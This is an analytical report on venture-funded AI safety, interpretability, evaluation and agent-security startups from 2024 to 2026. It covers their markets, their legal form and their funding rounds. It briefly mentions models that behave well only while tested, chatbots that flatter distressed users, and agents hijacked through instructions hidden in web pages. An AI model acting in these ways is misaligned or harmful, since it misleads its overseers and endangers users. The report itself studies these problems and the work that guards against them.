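# Venture-funded interpretability and AI safety startups, 2024–2026, and their part in the field's growth

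## The companies, the earlier sources of money, and the claim to be tested

AI safety startups are young companies that sell ways to understand, test, monitor or protect artificial intelligence systems. Most are funded mainly by venture capital, which is money invested in new companies in return for shares. Between 2024 and 2026 they raised sums without precedent in AI safety research, which had been small and, outside the big AI developers, mostly charitable. Some nonprofit research groups became companies. The number of people working on AI safety also grew in these years, but donors, governments and the big developers were paying for safety work too, so paying customers may not explain the growth.

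### The work these companies sell

The AI safety field is the people and organisations working to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or the systems' own misbehaviour. An everyday example of misbehaviour is a chatbot that flatters its user, which matters a great deal when a user in distress describes a dangerous plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists suicides among the incidents in which chatbots have played a part. AI security is a related field that protects AI systems and their users against attacks, data leaks and misuse. The two overlap, but a company can block every attack and still run a model that gives its customers harmful advice.

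Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings in order to explain, predict or change what it does. It is hard because developers train a modern AI model instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts the strengths of a vast number of connections in a neural network until the outputs improve, which leaves a very long list of numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. If a bank's model turned down a loan applicant, for example, an interpretability researcher would look inside the network for the patterns that led to the refusal, and might find that the applicant's postcode counted for more than their income.

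Evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack the model, looking for inputs that make it misbehave. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a model may behave well only while it is being tested.

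Monitoring means watching a model's actions, written reasoning or internal signals outside of tests, during training or use, to catch unwanted behaviour. Card companies do something similar when they flag a purchase in a country the cardholder has never visited.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the outside world, with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot can list train times to Manchester, while an agent can also buy the ticket, add the journey to your calendar and email the person you are meeting. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, is a well-known example. Agents carry more risk for whoever deploys them because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Agents also give attackers a new method, which is to take over an agent by hiding instructions in a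 web page or document that it reads.

### Shares, grants and the public benefit corporation

Venture capitalists buy part of a young company and make their money when it is sold or lists on a stock exchange. The company sells them new shares in rounds, starting with a "seed" round and going on to Series A, Series B and so on. Investors expect most of their companies to disappoint. A hypothetical fund might put $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all. If 12 return nothing and six return only what the fund put in, the fund gets back $30 million. To triple its money, it needs another $270 million from the last two companies, an average of 27 times the original stake in each.

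Returns at real funds follow roughly this pattern. Chen's *Why startups are hard* presents data in which good and outstanding funds lose money about equally often, but the biggest winners bring in about 90% of the outstanding funds' returns. This is why investors press founders about the size of the market. A safety product that every firm using agents might need is a much better candidate for a 27-fold return than one that only a handful of AI developers could ever buy. It also means that investors are betting on future customers, so a startup can raise a funding round before it has many.

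A foundation that makes a grant, by contrast, gives money for a stated purpose, takes no shares and expects no money back, so it can pay for work that has no buyer. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on trends in AI, which there is often little commercial reason to produce. The recipient remains dependent on grants, because success does not bring in revenue and the organisation has to ask for more money when the grant runs out.

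Until 2024 most independent safety organisations depended on grants from a few funders. The largest was Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which distributes mainly the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving itself describes its share of AI safety philanthropy as concentrated. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that organisations that could take Good Ventures money often got 80% of their funding from it. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), paid their own safety staff.

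Founders who take investors' money but want to keep a mission often choose to form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with shareholders like any other. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the statute governing PBCs in the US state where many companies incorporate, requires a PBC to name a specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. At least every two years, they must report to shareholders on how well the company has served its purpose.

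A PBC's directors owe the public no enforceable duty, so a customer or safety researcher who thinks the company has dropped its mission has no claim under these provisions. When directors make a decision that involves the balancing, they satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company, or at a listed company $2 million worth of shares if that is less, can sue over the balance. The company must publish its two-yearly statement only if its founding documents require it.

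Courts did not rule on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors until July 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), shareholders sued after a PBC short of capital agreed to a financing that could raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such single aim, and he dismissed the claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. So a safety startup's board could probably reject the highest bid if it thought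 the bidder would shelve the safety research, but it could probably also accept that bid.

### Four groups of company

In this report, a safety startup is a for-profit company, other than a frontier lab, whose main product or research is the interpretability, evaluation, monitoring or protection of AI models. The companies fall into four groups that differ in what they sell and to whom.

Interpretability companies look inside models. The best known is Goodfire, a San Francisco public benefit corporation that has built a platform it calls a "model design environment" for drawing insights out of a model, improving its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire also uses interpretability for scientific discovery, by extracting knowledge from models that people don't yet have. A customer can therefore buy interpretability for reasons that have little to do with safety.

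A second group tests frontier models, often before release. Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how far attackers could misuse a model and how well the model resists attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Alice red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, according to *Schwartz* (Dina, 2026), an article on the company's founder. The possible customers for this testing are a small number of rich buyers, namely the labs and some governments.

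Companies that monitor or protect deployed agents are aiming at a far larger market, because any business that uses agents is a possible customer. Many such businesses cannot say what their agents did yesterday, according to AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026). Asymptote's founders built an open-source tool that records agents' actions, and a Wall Street trading firm came across them while testing the tool on its own machines. In *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*, Dina (2026) writes that NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, offers to police "agent sprawl" inside large organisations and is seeking customers among European banks and governments that would like a supplier from outside America. Much of this work is AI security, and how much of it also counts as safety is debatable. A log of an agent's actions will help to catch both an agent that an outsider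 has hijacked and one that has gone wrong by itself, but a filter that stops staff pasting client data into a chatbot does nothing about agents that go wrong by themselves.

The last group proves software correct. Ordinary testing checks a program on only some inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program obeys a stated rule on every input the rule covers, for instance that a lift's doors never open while the lift is moving. The method is old and laborious, but its prospects have changed because AI systems now write enormous amounts of code that people cannot check by hand, and AI can also help to find the proofs. Sequent, a London company, sells a tool that searches for proofs that software follows its safety rules. Its backers include the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who is also a major donor to AI safety (Dina (2026), *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor,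 Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Researchers from Stanford and the National University of Singapore helped to found &Truth, a PBC, in early 2026, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. These companies are borderline cases under the definition because they check what AI produces rather than the model itself, so totals for "AI safety investment" vary depending on whether they are included.

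Frontier labs raised venture capital too. Tallinn, who has also made grants and backed a startup, led Anthropic's Series A. The labs are still better counted separately. Investors in a lab pay mainly for training and selling models, so the size of its funding round gives little idea of what it spends on safety. Labs also pay companies to test frontier models, so adding the labs' spending to the startups' would count some of the same money twice.

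### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that demand from firms deploying AI agents became a main driver of the number of people working on AI safety. It holds only if each of four things is true:

1. Venture money reached safety startups in amounts that matter beside the field's other income.
2. The startups spent it on safety work, and not mostly on sales or on ordinary security products with a new label.
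3. The money came because firms deploying agents wanted to buy that work.
4. The people whom the startups hired are additional, meaning that they would not otherwise have been doing safety work, and there are enough of them to count as a main driver.

BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety and has itself received grants from Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI safety needs startups* that successful companies are better placed than charities to attract money and staff, and that agents create new places to do safety work. An agent's action may pass through several services before it has any effect, and each service is a point where something can fail and where someone can install a check. Casper and Mindermann name concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, which suggests that firms have a reason to pay for reassurance, though they may instead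 decline to deploy agents and so buy nothing.

Investors' explanations need careful reading, because a company can raise money on the expectation that offices will widely use agents and still earn its revenue from other work. In *Partnering with Irregular*, the venture firm Sequoia says it invested partly because agents' abilities jumped during 2025, and reports that agents already write most of the code in many companies. That fits the claim. But Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes work that includes vetting the cyber capabilities of frontier models with the UK government, and the models Irregular tests include Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

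The requirement that people be additional is the easiest to overlook. If a researcher leaves a frontier lab's interpretability team for a startup, the field does not grow unless the lab fills the post with someone new to the field. The field does grow if the startup hires an engineer who would otherwise have worked on advertising software.

Three other explanations compete with commercial demand. One is philanthropy, which continued after venture capitalists arrived. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, posted on the forum LessWrong, still ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder in the field and counts 184 grants in 2025 from its fund for work on advanced AI. Grants have also supported some of the startups. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, a formal verification startup that began as a research nonprofit, and it supports the research training programme MATS, which reports that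 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. When a startup hires one of those alumni, it is unclear whether to credit the investor or the donor for the extra person in the field.

Another possible explanation for the growth is alarm at what models can do or have already done. People may have moved into safety because the technology frightened or fascinated them, with no customer involved. Coefficient Giving holds that AI progress has significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. Casper and Mindermann describe a steep rise in misuse, above all in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Alarm is hard to separate from market demand, because a frightened firm may also become a customer. The summary line of *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents* (Metinko, 2026) was that no one wants a rogue agent to go unchecked.

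Government and voluntary rules are the remaining candidate. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a developer will manage risks as its models improve. They also note that a few legal regimes have begun to turn such practices into requirements. A lab that has promised to test its models before release needs someone to do the testing, even if no business customer has asked for it.

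## Will anyone pay for safety? The economic arguments

The case for selling AI safety work rather than funding it with grants rests on five premises. Investors have far more money than donors. A company can judge from its revenue whether its work is useful. Products reach firms that would never act on a research paper. Companies can offer shares to attract staff. Once firms can buy a safeguard, governments can require them to use it. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes set out all five in a March 2026 BlueDot essay, though several founders and investors had already made parts of the case.

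Most of these writers stand to gain if they are right. Mawby is building a safety startup, and Landes helped create the BlueDot incubator that Mawby attended. Geoff Ralston, who argues for making safety profitable in *How profits can drive AI safety*, runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in companies trying to do that. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) came from AE Studio, a consulting company that planned to incubate such startups. One author disclosed that he and his husband held a stake in OpenAI. Esben Kran listed business opportunities for the research group Apart in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* (2024), and later co-founded Seldon, which funds AI security startups. *Inside Seldon Lab*, BlueDot Impact's page for a Seldon event, predicts that security for advanced AI will become the second-largest industry in history.

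Another list of company ideas, written when GPT-4 was current, gives its author's name only as Eric. He describes himself as a former co-founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch. Goodfire's seed round announcement gives the same history for its chief executive, Eric Ho, so the author is almost certainly Ho. He wrote that he would start an organisation in the new year. Founders know more than most people about what customers want, but they need to sound confident to raise money, so their market forecasts deserve more caution than their accounts of how the business works.

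### The size of the market

Mawby and Landes put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, an amount they compare to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Grant funding can also end suddenly. The FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in the six months before it collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong.

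However, the $190 billion was for AI of every kind, and investors will put it into safety only where they expect customers. Ho guessed that a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance, based on a comparison with finance and cybersecurity. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes a similar comparison in *The case for AGI safety products*, a post he published alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation. He notes that the IT security market is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, but says the share for AI could be much lower if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) turns out to be easy.

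Spending at these percentages would far exceed charitable funding. Kran compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. Spending 5% to 9% of the $67 billion on safety would come to $3.4 billion to $6 billion, or 13 to 24 times the $250 million. But when a reader asked whether the $67 billion already included a good deal of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability, Kran agreed that it did. Some of the forecast market therefore already exists as salaries at ordinary AI companies. A startup that wins this business may move existing work to a new employer and label it AI safety without adding much to it.

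### Harm that falls on other people

Even in a very large market, buyers may not pay for the protection that matters most, because they pay to avoid their own losses. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cost the company $5 million and other people $45 million. A monitoring tool would cut the chance to 1%. On average, the tool would save the company $50,000 a year (1% of $5 million) and save everyone, including the company, $500,000 (1% of $50 million). If the tool costs $100,000 a year, the company will turn it down, although the benefit to society is five times the price.

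Now suppose that the courts would make the company pay for the harm to others. The tool is then worth up to $500,000 to the company, so the company buys it. Partial liability could be enough, because the company breaks even on the tool once it expects to bear a ninth of other people's losses, which raises the amount it has at stake from $5 million to $10 million. But liability works only on companies with something to lose. A startup worth $8 million cannot lose more than that, however large the damages, so the tool is worth only $80,000 to it.

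Insurance can fill this gap if the law or a big customer requires the startup to carry cover for the full $50 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 million a year without the tool and $500,000 with it, so the startup would save far more than the tool's price. The insurer would also have a reason to find out whether the tool works. But if the startup insures only its own $5 million loss, its premium falls by just $50,000, which is too little to justify buying the tool. Ralston's fund has invested in the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents.

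Under a mandate, the company has to buy the tool whatever it thinks the tool is worth, but a reluctant buyer has little reason to care about quality. If the tool that satisfies the inspector cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, everyone together gains $50,000 a year from a $100,000 purchase.

A donor could also make the sale possible by paying a little over half the price. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recommend a similar division of labour. They point out that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value, and they want governments and others acting in the public interest to support the part that reduces accidents or misuse.

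Some evidence suggests that companies act when harm to others starts to cost them money. *Why AI safety should be for profit* describes how xAI restricted image generation by its chatbot Grok after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised images of real people. Character.AI announced new safety features only after families sued over young users' deaths. But the cases were chosen to make the point, and in the remaining one, about suicides and ChatGPT, the post describes OpenAI's legal defence but no new safeguard. The post also doesn't report that any of these companies bought a safeguard from a startup. Liability may lead developers to enlarge their own safety teams instead.

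Mawby and Landes argue that selling safeguards makes regulation easier, because governments can require only what companies are able to buy. That is plausible, but regulation can also increase demand for safeguards. Ho thought regulation might eventually force firms to use interpretability software, and Kran expected new laws to create a need for auditing and monitoring services. If a firm buys a tool because a rule requires it, lawmakers deserve much of the credit for the jobs at the company that makes it.

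### What a sale teaches the seller

Supporters value revenue as feedback as well as funding. *Don't default to nonprofit*, published by Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform that relies mostly on a 5% fee for income, notes that fundraising rounds from donors are 3 to 12 months apart, while sales can provide feedback within days. Mawby and Landes add that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers, even if it is working on the wrong problem, while a company that fails at least learns that its approach didn't work.

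Kat Woods argued in *Should you start a for profit AI safety org* that funders distort a nonprofit's aims only slightly, because they usually want to improve the world too, while customers, who mostly want to improve their own lives, distort a company's aims massively. Dave Orr replied in the comments that even a great test of agents' autonomy achieves nothing if nobody adopts it, so a company that has to sell its tests to labs may learn something that matters. Woods granted that profit and impact sometimes go together, but held that sales show only whether a company has solved its customers' immediate problems, not whether advanced AI has become safer.

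The example of the hypothetical monitoring tool suggests that sales can be a poor guide even to whether a product does what customers want. A company has about a 90% chance of going five years without a serious failure if it doesn't use the tool, and about 95% if it does. Most customers would have had the same experience with a useless tool, so their renewals are weak evidence that it works. Customers can judge a tool much better when the failures it prevents are small and frequent. A firm whose agent leaks data every week will soon notice whether a filter has stopped the leaks.

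Revenue is therefore a good guide if the small, frequent failures resemble the rare and terrible ones. Hobbhahn treats this as the crux of the case. He expects the first AI systems that can do safety research on their own to be scaled-up versions of today's models, in which case much of what companies learn now will carry over. One of his examples is access controls, which can stop both a dishonest employee and a misaligned AI from reading certain files. He says his argument should not convince anyone who believes safety mainly depends on a theoretical breakthrough.

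Demand for safety may also come too late. The founder of Andon Labs, a startup, expects people to pay to have AI's dangers dealt with once those dangers start to hurt them, but a catastrophe would have to be prevented beforehand. Hobbhahn argues that founders who care about extreme risks will prepare for them before customers ask, which companies run purely for profit probably won't.

### Safer agents, and more of them

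Researchers who publish a finding have to hope that someone at the right company reads it and acts. If the finding is made into a product, the company can decide whether to budget for it, and large organisations make such decisions every day. Mawby and Landes compare the situation to card fraud. Payment processors and card networks can stop some fraud more easily than banks can, so it would be odd to leave prevention to banks alone, even though the bank releases the money in every fraud.

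They also list companies that spread a safety measure without waiting for a law. Volvo gave away the patent on its three-point seatbelt, saving an estimated one million lives, and Apple put fingerprint data on a separate chip in its phones. These are weaker precedents for safety startups than they look, because Volvo made its money from cars and Apple from phones, and both could treat safety as a feature. A startup that sells only a safety product cannot easily give it away.

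A product that makes agents more dependable may also lead firms to use more of them. One reader of the BlueDot essay argued that the difficulty of getting AI to behave slows its development significantly, and that fixing the small problems would speed it up. A co-author replied that money and appeals to national security drive the race between labs, whether or not safety research is available. Responding to a similar worry about Apollo's monitoring products, Hobbhahn said they would probably make commercial AI more useful but would hardly affect the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time on making models more capable.

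These replies cover how fast the best models improve, but not how many agents firms run. Suppose 10 companies use the agent in the invented example without the tool, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. Together they can expect 0.2 serious failures a year. If the tool halves that risk and reassures 20 more companies enough to adopt the agent, and all 30 use the tool, they can expect 0.3. When a tool halves the risk but use more than doubles as a result, total harm rises, although the extra agents may do enough good to make up for it.

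Nobody in this debate has measured the effect. One co-author of AE Studio's call estimated that voluntary restraint slows capabilities progress by at most 5% and roughly halves safety progress, but admitted that such comparisons are hard to make. In an earlier AE Studio survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. These researchers were judging their own line of work and could be wrong.

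### Staff, secrets and drift

The premise about staff is the most relevant to the field's size. Startups can offer employees shares, which nonprofits cannot, and Manifund adds that companies can pay market wages with less scrutiny. AE Studio points out in its call that many engineers care about AI safety but lack the skills for independent research. If there were more safety companies, these engineers could join one instead of helping to make AI more capable, and the field would grow. But shares will also tempt researchers away from nonprofits and labs.

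A related objection is that if safety sells, ordinary profit-seekers will sell it anyway. Mawby and Landes reply that markets leave obvious gaps for years. Online payments dated from the 1990s, but nobody made them really easy for software developers until Stripe in 2010. Hobbhahn adds that outsiders would struggle to build good products, because the people who understand the risks best mostly work in nonprofits and frontier labs. This is a good reason for safety researchers to found companies, but it also counts against the claim that startups enlarge the field, since it implies they will take some of their most important staff from other safety jobs.

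The defence of commercial secrecy also depends on where a company's staff come from. Companies have reason to hide their findings from competitors, and a reader of AE Studio's call noted that founders who hope to sell their startup to a big AI developer have a further reason not to publish everything. Mawby and Landes respond that the research would not exist without the company, so the field loses nothing when it is kept secret. They say this assumes that companies bring in new people and resources. If a startup that doesn't publish hires a researcher from a nonprofit that does, the field has no more researchers than before, and less of their work is published.

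Shares also give everyone involved a reason to pursue profit. Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* explains an argument by the economists Glaeser and Shleifer about why nonprofits exist. Nobody at a nonprofit can take the profits home, so it can credibly commit to pursuing them less aggressively. A company with shareholders gives up that advantage.

Hobbhahn calls the danger "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, then find that the labs will pay more for capability tests or training environments. Or the labs may prove too small a market, so the company turns to business customers whose problems have little to do with extreme risk. Each step has a plausible justification, such as that growth will fund more safety work later. Sometimes the justification is true, which makes motivated reasoning hard to spot, and Hobbhahn says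 he worries about his own. One reader argued instead that founders should build whatever sells and return to safety with more money and a larger team, since many successful startups change direction at least once.

Mawby and Landes accept that many startups will drift from their original mission, but argue that this is often healthy because the mission may have been bad. That is fair when customers can see the problem better than the founders. But when the harm falls on other people, customers have no reason to correct a company that has stopped preventing it.

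People disagree about how often safety companies drift. A reader of the BlueDot essay wrote that they almost inevitably end up making things worse, and a co-author replied that there were too few examples to call this a pattern. Critics usually cite OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2024 OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*. But both companies make their money from increasingly capable models, so they are a poor guide to companies that sell monitoring.

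Founders can try to protect themselves by taking investment late, which Kran advises so that they keep control. Many also become a PBC, though the legal duties are loose. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, said no investor in its seed round had seemed to care that it was a PBC. That is convenient for founders, but it may also mean that investors do not expect the form to constrain anyone. ECGI's corporate governance paper *Aligned structuring of AI startups* warns that investors and big technology companies may have a lot of informal influence whatever the formal controls, because startups depend on them for money and computing power.

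### From the easiest work to sell to the hardest

According to Manifund, customers will pay only for something the seller can withhold from people who don't pay. They will also pay more readily when it prevents losses that are their own and happen often. These criteria give a rough ranking of the main kinds of safety work by how easily a company can sell them.

Defence against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions for AI agents to follow, is probably the easiest safety product to sell. The customer is often the one harmed, attacks are common enough to show whether the defence works, and firms already have security budgets. A reader of BlueDot's essay advised founders to enter the market through security because businesses already fear attacks and pay for protection.

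Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the most obvious product that could both make money and reduce extreme risks, but he adds that this has not yet been shown in practice. Ho expected monitoring to be a real but crowded software business. Startups that had raised $50 million to $100 million to monitor older kinds of machine learning were already adapting their products, and established firms such as Datadog had the customers. He also thought most of what customers watched for would be mundane.

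Model evaluation is harder to place because it has few buyers. Ho had the impression that labs wanted little besides red-teaming, evaluations and data labelling. He warned that nonprofits were offering evaluations free and that governments might carry out audits themselves. Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024), in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, nevertheless counted more than 20 evaluation startups. With only a handful of labs to sell to, many of these startups will have to look for ordinary business customers. Selling to labs also creates a conflict of interest. Manifund thinks an organisation that wants to be a watchdog over the labs probably shouldn't take their money.

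Interpretability was still at an early stage when Ho wrote his list. He suggested giving the software away and charging for support, mainly to companies that needed to explain their models' decisions. Hobbhahn is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks a method that really worked would apply to both commercial problems and extreme risks. Until someone has such a method, investors are funding research in the hope that it leads to a product.

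Alignment theory, which includes mathematical work on how very capable systems would behave, produces almost nothing that a company could sell. Its results are most useful when everyone can read them, and they would benefit anyone whom a future system might harm, among others. Hobbhahn thinks the research groups MIRI and ARC, which do this kind of work, should not be companies. He says much the same of most research on AI governance.

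This ordering makes the claim about commercial demand testable. If paying customers drove the field's growth, most of the new jobs should be in security and monitoring, with few in theory. If the work that nobody buys grew just as fast, donors or alarm would be the likelier cause. Only evidence of what investors, employees and customers did can settle how much of the harm from agents falls on the firms that use them, how many startup employees came from outside the field, or how often companies drift.

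## What the records of investments and acquisitions show

Investors put substantial money into safety startups, which had to happen if paying customers were to drive the field's growth. Fifteen funding rounds between July 2024 and November 2026 add up to about $810 million, more than 70% of it raised in 2026. But donors gave about three times as much in 2025 and expected to do so again in 2026. About two-thirds of the venture money went to companies that sell security, either alone or alongside safety testing.

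### Fifteen rounds

A valuation is the value of a whole company implied by what investors paid for their part of it.

| Date | Company | Main work | Amount | Known valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lakera | Protecting AI applications | $20M | – | Atomico |
| August 2024 | Haize Labs | Testing models | $12.5M | – | General Catalyst |
| August 2024 | Goodfire | Interpretability | $7M | – | Lightspeed |
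| March 2025 | SplxAI | Protecting agents | $7M | – | LAUNCHub |
| April 2025 | Virtue AI | Protecting AI applications | $30M | – | Lightspeed, Walden Catalyst |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | Interpretability | $50M | – | Menlo |
| July 2025 | Promptfoo | Testing and protecting AI applications | $18.4M | – | Insight Partners |
| September 2025 | Irregular | Testing frontier models | $80M | $450M (press reports) | Sequoia, Redpoint |
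| January 2026 | WitnessAI | Protecting AI applications and agents | $58M | – | Sound Ventures |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | Interpretability | $150M | $1.25B | B Capital |
| May 2026 | Gray Swan | Testing frontier models, protecting agents | $40M | – | Wing, Madrona |
| August 2026 | Zenity | Protecting agents | $125M | – | Norwest |
| August 2026 | Alice | Testing frontier models, protecting AI applications | $140M | $700M to about $1B | Apax Digital |
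| October 2026 | &Truth | Formal verification | $70M | – | Not named |
| November 2026 | Sequent | Formal verification | $2.2M | – | Metaplanet, Frachtis |

The true total is higher. Raindrop, NeuralTrust and Asymptote, which all help companies monitor their agents, together raised another $60.5 million. WitnessAI had raised at least $27 million before its January round, going by the total in SecurityWeek's *WitnessAI Raises $58 Million for AI Security Platform*. The figure for Haize Labs is the least certain because it comes from a company profile on a jobs site, Simplify's *Haize Labs*.

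Counting everything a company has ever raised can overstate investment in AI safety. Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that Alice, formerly ActiveFence, has raised $280 million in total. The company spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material, and the latest $140 million is for using that archive to test AI models. Much of the earlier money probably paid for other work.

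The amounts invested are better evidence than valuations. B Capital and others invested $150 million in Goodfire at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If that valuation includes the new money, they got 12% of the company, and the other $1.1 billion is not money Goodfire can spend on researchers. Alice published no valuation. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that it was close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million. If these figures also include the new money, the new investors own between 14% and 20% of Alice. Irregular's $450 million valuation also comes from press reports, and neither Irregular nor SecurityWeek gives a valuation.

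The amounts raised reflect what investors expect but show little about sales. &Truth raised $70 million with no product, price or public customer, according to TrustList. Gray Swan raised less, $40 million, though it already had more than 20 customers (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). Sequent raised only $2.2 million, although the cryptocurrency exchange Curve was already paying for its proofs (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*).

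### The total without AI security

Six of the companies mainly sell AI security: Lakera, SplxAI, Virtue AI, Promptfoo, WitnessAI and Zenity. Lakera's software detects attempts to enter malicious prompts into a language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lakera AI raises $20M to ward off malicious prompts* (2024). Virtue AI is selling to security chiefs who use several tools for different AI weaknesses, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). Without these six, the total falls from $810 million to $552 million.

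Irregular, Alice, Gray Swan and Haize Labs are harder to classify as safety or security companies. Gray Swan does clearly safety-related work: its evaluations appear in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe how they tested a model. Link adds that the company runs a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. The competition has produced over a million attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train two products for businesses. One attacks a customer's agents before release, and the other blocks dangerous behaviour once the agents are running. The same work therefore serves both safety and security, so the $40 million cannot sensibly be divided between them.

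If all four are excluded as security companies, $279 million is left. Also excluding the two formal verification companies leaves $207 million, all of it invested in Goodfire. The boom in "AI safety investment" could therefore amount to $810 million for 13 companies or $207 million for one, depending on the definition.

A looser definition would make the total larger still. RunSybil raised $40 million for AI agents that hack into companies' software to find its weak points (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). It is not in the table because it uses AI to secure other software, but investors and journalists may not make that distinction.

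The companies also had different plans for the money. WitnessAI (2026) said it would expand its product and its global sales and marketing. Zenity (2026) listed global expansion first, and Gray Swan listed sales and marketing ahead of its work with the labs. Goodfire said its seed money would pay for engineers and researchers, and it promised more research as well as a product in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. These were only intentions, and a company that hires salespeople can hire researchers too, but a dollar invested in Goodfire probably bought more safety research than a dollar invested in WitnessAI.

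### Who put up the money

General venture firms led the funding rounds of Irregular, Gray Swan and Virtue AI. Another general firm, Lightspeed, led Goodfire's seed round in August 2024, which Juniper Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI safety, also joined. General firms led Goodfire's next two rounds as well. These rounds give little support to the idea that people worried about AI took the first risks and ordinary investors followed once the companies looked sound.

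Sequent's round is the only one in the table known to have a safety-minded lead investor. Metaplanet, the investment firm of the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn, led it jointly with Frachtis, and the whole round was less than 0.3% of the total. &Truth's may be another, since the company credits "formative AI safety and venture capital leaders" with its $70 million, without naming them. Announcements rarely give each investor's contribution, so Juniper's share of Goodfire's rounds is also unknown. A small early investor can also help a company in ways other than money, for example by vouching for its research to firms that cannot judge it.

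Safety-minded money may have come first as donations, which paid for research and training before there were many companies to invest in. In that sense general investors followed donors, though they were drawn by the researchers.

It is also hard to tell which investors have a safety motive. When Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. That is a safety reason, but a company that sells AI models also has a commercial interest in being able to steer them. Menlo, which led the round, looks like a general investment firm, but it runs the Anthology Fund with Anthropic, and that fund invested in RunSybil. Sound Ventures, which led WitnessAI's round, was an early investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with stakes in both a safety startup and a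 lab gains from the startup's sales, and gains again if the startup's product makes businesses more willing to buy the lab's agents.

Some of the investors were large companies, which may want early access to a technology, or a partner, as much as a return. Gray Swan's investors include the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the data company Snowflake, which has built Gray Swan's protection into its own platform. Samsung or one of its investment arms put money into Gray Swan, WitnessAI and Alice. According to Dina, the security company SentinelOne took part in Alice's round and so owns a stake in a firm that sells to the same buyers. Such investments suggest that the product is useful to somebody, but they could make demand look broader than it is if a startup's investors are also its first customers.

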